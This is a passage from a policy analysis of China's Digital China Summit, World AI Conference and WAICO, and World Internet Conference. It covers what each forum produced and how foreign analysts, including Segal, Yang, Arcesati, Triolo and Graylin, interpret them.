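The official commitment to open source has limits. Under Point 3 of the Chair's Statement, open-source development should proceed "in a responsible manner", with protection for intellectual property and respect for companies' own choices, so a Chinese company could keep its best model closed without departing from the text. At Wuzhen, Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business, warned that open source does not mean having no boundaries, and that developers still had to find a balance between sharing and preventing risk. His warning, as 经济日报 reported it, was about safety, while the Shanghai statement gives at least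 as much weight to companies' rights.

### What each forum produces

#### Policy for Chinese institutions in Fuzhou

The National Bureau of Statistics and the CAC were among the 12 ministries and agencies that released documents in Fuzhou, according to the Fujian government. The main document was the NDA's Digital China Development Report for 2025. Xinhua's *Report shows China leads in AI patents, digital economy booms* (2026) lists its chief findings:

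- China holds 60 per cent of the world's AI patents;
- the core AI industry is worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan;
- the core digital industries account for more than 10.5 per cent of GDP;
- the country has more than 110,000 high-quality datasets and 306 green computing facilities.

Officials and investors can use these capacity figures to judge how far the national strategy has progressed, but a count of patents or datasets does not measure whether AI systems are safe.

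Governance at this summit often means managing resources inside China, as a session on computing shows. According to CGTN (2026), the international arm of China's state television, a national platform for monitoring and allocating computing power now connects nearly three-quarters of the country's AI computing capacity. Liu Liehong, the head of the NDA, wants computing power to be widely accessible and available on demand. The session's three reports covered the national network, the links between computing and communications, and progress in Jiangxi province. Foreign governments could learn from how China manages its computing power, but they have no part in managing it.

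The Fuzhou documents may still have a more direct effect on AI companies' behavior than the Shanghai speeches. Chinese ministries can enforce the policies and standards they issue, at least the mandatory ones, while companies follow a statement of principles voluntarily.

#### A new organisation and Chinese pledges in Shanghai

The Shanghai conference's most durable product is WAICO, which Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the body is outside the UN system and that its 29 founders include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. Any country may join. The Chair's Statement gives WAICO's purpose as narrowing the gap in AI between countries by helping the Global South to develop, use and govern the technology. Its principles include the UN Charter, equality and respect for national sovereignty. The statement presents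 governance as a skill for members to acquire, but does not give WAICO a specific task in controlling dangerous AI. Analysts outside China also debate WAICO's purpose.

Xi announced three pledges at the same time, all for the next five years. China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars. It will set up centres for AI applications with six regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and ASEAN. It will also help 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese early-warning system for dangerous weather. These are China's own commitments and don't depend on WAICO. They are specific enough to check, but modest in scale. The training places come to 1,000 a year, or fewer than ten for each developing country if China divides them evenly.

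The visiting leaders' remarks suggest why such offers appeal to them. Caixin Global reported that Cambodian Prime Minister Hun Manet wanted developing countries to have better access to advanced models and computing power. Kazakh President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev offered to host a WAICO office for Central Asia. Thai Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul wanted AI to help fight online fraud and human trafficking.

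Chinese agencies released several more documents during the conference. The NDRC and other departments issued an action plan on AI cooperation covering eight areas, including data, computing power and open source, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). A second plan, on ethics, covers the whole life cycle of an AI system and how to sort risks by type and level. China Central Television describes the ethics plan as an appeal to other countries to coordinate their policies.

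The CAC contributed an initiative on the global governance of AI agents. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* notes that the initiative has a section on "respecting diverse governance models". That wording fits Xi's point about civilisations and would let each government keep its own rules. The Xinhua commentary by 张 and colleagues lists an initiative on trust and interoperability between agents, which may be the same document. Interoperability, the ability of agents from different makers to work together, requires common technical standards even where national laws differ.

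#### Initiatives and research in Wuzhen

The WIC has no member states, so its Action Initiative can appeal to governments but not bind them. CCTV's account mentions no contributors, sums or deadlines for the shared computing pools or the seed fund. China's pledges in Shanghai were less ambitious, but China is clearly responsible for carrying them out.

The summit also produced a guide to e-commerce for developing countries and a study of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's closing report. The study's Chinese title translates as "Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026: Risk Perception and Collaborative Governance". It probably came from the WIC's Specialized Committee on AI, because the committee had put almost the same subject in its 2026 work plan.

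The WIC set up this committee in 2024 as its first permanent specialist body. By November 2025 it had more than 190 experts, according to China Daily (2025), and had held over ten meetings that year. Wang Jian chairs the committee, which runs programmes on standards, on industry, and on safety and governance. The WIC also held a forum on AI security and governance in Hong Kong in April 2026, which the CAC's chief engineer attended, China Daily (2026) reported.

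Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh lead the safety and governance programme. Zeng directs a centre for AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, was the founding executive director of its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival. Zeng told the 2026 summit that current models are prone to harmful output and to "alignment" faults, in which their behaviour departs from what people intend. He wanted even developing countries with little computing power to set up ways of assessing risk.

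The programme gives foreign researchers a regular place in a Chinese-led discussion of safety, which a speech or a yearly summit cannot do. Most of its members are still Chinese. The World Internet Conference lists 24 member organisations, and only three are clearly foreign: the Arab ICT Organization, the Cloud Security Alliance and Sri Lanka's computer emergency team. Four of the 12 invited experts come from outside China. The committee can study the risks of frontier AI and publish its findings, but only governments can turn them into rules.

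## How foreign analysts read each forum

Foreign analysts mostly treat the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen as a campaign for cyber sovereignty and the World AI Conference in Shanghai as a bid to lead the governance of AI. They have written a good deal about the strategy behind the Digital China Summit in Fuzhou but, it seems, very little about the summit itself. Some analysts attended the events, where they could tell whether delegates had a real discussion. Others closely read speeches and state media, and one counted words in a newspaper. Official texts can show what the government wants to say, but not whether it persuaded anyone.

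### Wuzhen as a vehicle for cyber sovereignty

Wuzhen's reputation abroad owes much to an incident at the first conference, in November 2014. DigiChina's *China's World Internet Conference Struggles to Live Up to Its Name* (2018) reports that Chinese officials slipped a draft "Wuzhen Declaration" under the doors of delegates' hotel rooms around midnight and gave them until 8 a.m. to suggest changes. The draft called for respect for the cyber sovereignty of all nations, according to a 2022 account by the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese state media. DigiChina thought the episode might have ruined the conference's chance of serious international engagement from the outset.

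Konstantinos Komaitis, an internet policy specialist, gives a slightly different account in Brookings' *Protecting the open internet from China's latest governance body*. He writes that the draft came from an unknown source and that few delegates signed it when asked. But a text so close to Chinese policy is unlikely to have come from anyone except the hosts, and in both accounts the delegates had no part in drafting it.

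Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, attended the next conference. He wrote in *Final Thoughts on China's World Internet Conference* that his main takeaway was Xi's promotion of cyber sovereignty. He found the rest disappointing. The panels had too many speakers, who rarely responded to one another and left little time for questions. He acknowledged that he might have missed livelier sessions, but everyone he spoke to had the same complaint. He had heard that discussion was freer at a closed session on cybersecurity, which many people could not get into.

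According to DigiChina, a senior CAC official used that closed session each year to hear foreign companies' and governments' worries about China's Cybersecurity Law. Wuzhen gave some foreigners useful access to the regulator, but they discussed the rules of the Chinese market, and there was no serious debate on the larger question of who should govern the internet. DigiChina published this assessment just before the 2018 summit, so its comments on that year were a forecast. It also said Xi was likely to appear in person, but he sent a letter instead.

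There was little debate, partly because of who stayed away. The United States sent junior embassy staff because it did not want to endorse a Chinese-led alternative to the multistakeholder system, and the European Commission sent mid-level officials to take notes. Russia and the Central Asian states sent senior delegations. China Daily made a similar point in 2015, quoting a European business representative who said that the absentees had made a mistake and that Lu Wei, then head of the CAC, was willing to listen. Segal thought the hosts' insistence made them less convincing. His description of the panels also suggests that more senior Western guests would not have produced a debate without a different format.

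The WIC's conversion into an international organisation in 2022 raised a new question about how independent it would be. David Bandurski, director of the China Media Project, read the state media reports on its founding and predicted that the CAC would run the Secretariat from within, making the WIC an arm of the Party's foreign propaganda with foreign members as token supporters. The organisation was only days old, so he based his prediction on the Party's usual practice. The CAC's minister was later chosen as chair, which supports his suspicion but does not establish who runs the Secretariat.

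Komaitis believed that Beijing wanted the organisation to displace existing bodies such as the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting open to companies and civic groups. He doubted that it could, because China still depended on those bodies to advance its proposals and few governments wanted China to write the rules. He conceded that the UN forum had produced few tangible results since 2006, which gave China an opening. He also thought that Beijing could spread parts of its model without any conference, by selling surveillance technology and telecommunications networks.

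China responds to these criticisms that its system is fairer. In 2015 Xi based cyber sovereignty on the equality of states under the UN Charter, and in 2022 he told the new organisation that all countries must create the future of cyberspace together. Bandurski objects that rights would then belong to states and not to the people who use the internet. Komaitis adds that the conference neither invited nor welcomed civil society. The two sides mean different things by participation, and a meeting could give every government an equal voice while still excluding a government's critics.

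#### What a count of words can show

*World Internet Conference and China's Promotion of Cyber Sovereignty* (Yang, 2024) is the most systematic study of the Wuzhen conference's message. Grace Yang, a doctoral researcher at the Free University of Berlin, asked why China kept holding the conference despite Western criticism. She hypothesised that China uses it to promote cyber sovereignty in language its target audience already accepts, and to build alliances with countries sceptical of the Western model.

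Yang collected the conference's official documents and 906 reports that mentioned it in the global edition of China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper, from January 2014 to August 2023. She used software to count the most frequent words and phrases and track some of them over time, and she read the main speeches and documents herself. She also planned to measure the tone of the coverage but reports no result.

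| Word in the 906 China Daily reports | Times it appears |
|---|---|
| technology | 1,462 |
| security | 931 |
| government | 610 |
| sovereignty | 179 |
| freedom | 67 |
| multilateralism | 16 |
| democracy | 15 |
| censorship | 3 |
| multistakeholder | 0 |

Yang concludes that the coverage stresses sovereignty, government and technical progress and avoids awkward subjects. The low count for "censorship" supports the claim about avoidance. The claim about sovereignty is weaker, since the word appears only about once in every five reports, and "technology" appears eight times as often. China Daily covered the conference mainly as a story about technology and business.

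The zero for "multistakeholder" may also be misleading, because newspapers often hyphenate the word and a simple count could miss that spelling. Yang's count for "human right" is also zero, but a program that counts single words cannot find a two-word phrase. Her list of frequent words includes "byline" and "length", which are probably labels from the news database, so she seems to have done little to clean the text.

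Yang's reading of the speeches is more convincing. Xi's four principles of 2015 resemble the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which China proposed to its Asian neighbours in the 1950s. Both lists begin with respect for sovereignty. Asian and African states expanded the Five Principles at a 1955 conference in Bandung, Indonesia, which led to the Non-Aligned Movement of countries outside the Cold War blocs. Yang argues that China chose this language to win support from the Movement's members. She also traces how Chinese institutes developed the idea of cyber sovereignty in papers released at the World Internet Conference from 2019. The first paper defined the term, the second added duties such as not interfering in other countries, and the third presented it as a principle of international law.

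Yang names more than 60 governments that regularly took part, most of them members of the Movement. But the Movement has 120 members, so any large meeting of developing countries would include many of them. She also notes that 52 of the 119 countries that voted in 2018 for a UN resolution setting up a working group on the role of states in cyberspace often attended Wuzhen. This is weak evidence of the conference's influence, because some of its regular guests already shared China's views. China, Russia and their Central Asian partners had proposed a code of conduct for states at the UN in 2011, three years before the first conference.

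Coverage in one state newspaper is good evidence of what Beijing wanted foreigners to read about Wuzhen, but it does not show what delegates thought. Yang acknowledges that she did not study how developing countries received the message. Her data end in 2023 and the other assessments are older, so they do not show how foreigners see the summit's more recent work on AI. The WIC's safety programme, which a Cambridge researcher helps to lead, may offer the kind of exchange that Segal found lacking.

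### Shanghai and the meaning of safety

Most of the disagreement over the 2026 World AI Conference appears in two collections of comments. DigiChina's *Forum* has contributions from five specialists, most of whom worked from the speeches and documents. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), published by the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, adds the impressions of three people who were in Shanghai. Both groups ask whether China's leaders now share the worries of foreign AI safety researchers.

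Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a German research institute, says Xi's speech contained his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. In January he had raised a similar alarm about future technologies in general. But "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, seemed to use it to mean preserving human judgement and power. Arcesati therefore finds it unclear whether the leadership worries about alignment as foreign researchers understand it. Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks is the best sign that it might.

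Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of a speech, but Xi gave it a prominent place, and he had discussed it at some length at a science conference a few days earlier. The two speeches together are better evidence of a shift than the order of points in one. Lu argues that safety seemed a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. Now that they are close to the best American ones, she says, China needs to address foreign concerns if it wants to lead and to sell its models abroad. She leaves open whether the concern is sincere.

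Paul Triolo, who attended in both 2025 and 2026, goes further and calls Xi's remarks groundbreaking. His main evidence is the growth of Chinese institutions that test AI systems. The Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own large models and runs OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of tests for other developers' models. In Shanghai, its director presented a system that would check a model's abilities, safety and use of tools throughout its development. Institutes in Beijing, including Zeng Yi's, study which risks to test for. But Triolo notes that the laboratory would be judging its own competitors, and he found little public evidence that it can demand access to a company's model before release.

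Alvin Wang Graylin left the same conference with a different impression. His contacts close to the regulators understood "safety" as security and control of information, meaning keeping AI output within the state's content rules. The companies that build the leading models treated safety as compliance and already found the rules burdensome. Loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, though some safety institutes were paying it more attention. He expects foreign proposals about loss of control to make little progress, and thinks cooperation against cyber, biological and chemical misuse has better prospects.

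These accounts conflict less than they seem to because Arcesati and Lu describe what Xi said, Triolo mostly describes researchers, and Graylin describes regulators and companies. Xi may have named the risk, and researchers may be learning to test for it, before regulators and companies have changed their practice. Graylin's evidence is the most relevant to how Chinese AI companies behave, although he does not name his contacts or say how many there were. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research consultancy, expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release. If those tests cover loss of control as well as forbidden content, Triolo's view will look stronger.

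Some Chinese participants responded to American critics by telling Graylin that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power, because laboratories that are short of it cut corners on testing. The argument is self-interested, and extra chips would also help those laboratories build stronger models. But the restrictions do make safety testing harder, since testing an advanced model takes computing power.

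In *China's vision for global AI governance* (Xiao, 2026), a commentary written before the conference opened, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University makes a broader case for China's priorities, arguing that better healthcare, education and farming are often more urgent for developing countries than debates about the most advanced models. Graylin's account of a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva that July lends this some support. Of more than 1,500 submissions, most of those from non-government groups put safety first, while governments prioritized building their own capacity.

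### What WAICO is for

Schaefer sees WAICO as a "deliberate counterweight" to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI, and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese chips, models and software. She calls it a bet that countries which cannot afford the best American models, and had no part in creating the existing institutions, will prefer one based in Shanghai. China's earlier attempts to found such bodies had little success. She thinks this offer is more attractive than most, but wants to see a broader range of members before calling it a success.

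Graylin agrees about the motive but draws a different conclusion. He thinks China wants WAICO to set standards and create dependence before the UN can agree on anything binding, but that in practice WAICO's training and computing programmes will complement a Global Fund for AI that the UN secretary-general has proposed for much the same purposes. He therefore wants the United States to engage with WAICO rather than boycott it and leave the subject to China. The United States could do so as an observer, by helping to write standards for testing AI, or by linking WAICO's programmes to the UN fund.

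The case for engagement depends on how much influence outsiders would have. Graylin concedes that WAICO could give Chinese standards multilateral cover. An observer may have little power to prevent that, but staying out would not prevent it either. WAICO's first programme of work should help analysts judge how much influence outsiders would have, because it will show whether members are writing standards together or mainly receiving Chinese training and equipment.

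Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, points out that Washington is not the intended audience. American officials may dismiss Xi's words about the diversity of civilisations, but most countries have no leading AI company and have reason to fear exclusion, so the absence of Western democracies from WAICO is a poor measure of its appeal. Costigan also doubts that China would put diversity before its political interests. For example, she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's development of a language model in traditional Chinese characters and local languages, which is intended to reduce Taiwan's dependence on Chinese technology.

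The Chinese reply is that WAICO follows the UN Charter and provides what richer countries have not. Xiao writes that AI governance should deliver public goods and not become a tool for containing rivals, and warns that global governance cannot work if every country writes its own rulebook. This warning is a fair objection to American restrictions, but it could also apply to WAICO, since China has created another institution outside the UN.

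China's offer also depends on its companies continuing to share their models. Graylin cites press reports from July 2026 that Beijing was considering export controls on the most advanced Chinese models, although the heads of Chinese laboratories told him they were under no pressure to close theirs. Kristy Loke, a researcher on China's AI governance who wrote for the same collection, thinks a blanket ban is unlikely because openness has served China well at home and abroad. If Beijing did restrict exports, it would be subjecting developing countries to the kind of controls it criticises the United States for.

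WAICO is also the latest step in Thome's account of the conference, which she bases on official documents. She argues that the conference began as a forum for domestic AI policy and became a platform for China's global ambitions. Her evidence includes a declaration on AI governance in 2024, a 13-point global action plan in 2025 and the founding of WAICO in 2026. The conference has clearly taken on a diplomatic role, but it has kept its domestic one. Graylin counted more than 200 robotics firms on the exhibition floor. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, found crowds of visitors there, while officials and academics gave speeches in a building across the street.

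### Fuzhou: the strategy and the summit

Dorman and Hemmings wrote in 2023 that the Digital China strategy was "mostly unknown in the West", though their own notes cite work on China's data policy from MERICS and the European Union's security research institute, so specialists were already following part of it. They argue, from a close reading of Party documents and state media, that Digital China is the world's first digital grand strategy. In their view, the Party believes that whoever best manages data will win the competition between great powers, and it now considers control of data as important to its survival as control of the media or the army.

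American officials have since taken a close interest in the NDA, which now plans the strategy. On 30 April 2026, the second day of the Fuzhou summit, the trade policy analyst Nigel Cory testified about the agency to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Cory (2026) quotes Tom Nunlist of Trivium China, who expected the CAC to remain in charge of data security while the NDA handled development. Cory thinks their roles are less clearly divided. The CAC drafted its own rules for classifying financial data in January 2026, and he expects security to take priority over development whenever the two conflict. If he is right, the CAC's lower place on the summit's list of hosts does not mean it has lost authority over data.

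In August the staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a longer study of the data market that the NDA is trying to build. The share of data sales that pass through official exchanges rose from under 5 per cent in 2021 to about 20 per cent in 2024. But private companies are reluctant to share valuable data, and much of what the exchanges offer is of poor quality. Each of the largest exchanges handles at most a few billion yuan a year, in a market worth more than 200 billion. These findings are a useful check on the achievements officials present in Fuzhou, but the study's main text never mentions the summit.

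Foreign analysts appear to have published little or nothing about the Digital China Summit itself, probably because few foreigners attend and because analysts can read the policies and reports that ministries release there without attending. Almost everything known about the summit therefore comes from its organisers and Chinese media. The summit may still be important despite the lack of foreign analysis.

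Analysts interested in the international side of China's data policy look mainly at the World Data Organization, which China launched in Beijing in March 2026. It has more than 200 members from about 40 countries, including companies, universities and think tanks. Cory and the commission's staff both see it as a way to spread Chinese rules and standards. The organisation says its mission is to close the "data divide" between countries, and the head of a UN commission on science and technology spoke at its founding. In its main policy document on data, from 2022, China also calls for resistance to "data hegemony", which Cory takes to mean American export controls and sanctions. China thus defends its data policy abroad much as it defends cyber sovereignty and WAICO, but mainly outside Fuzhou.
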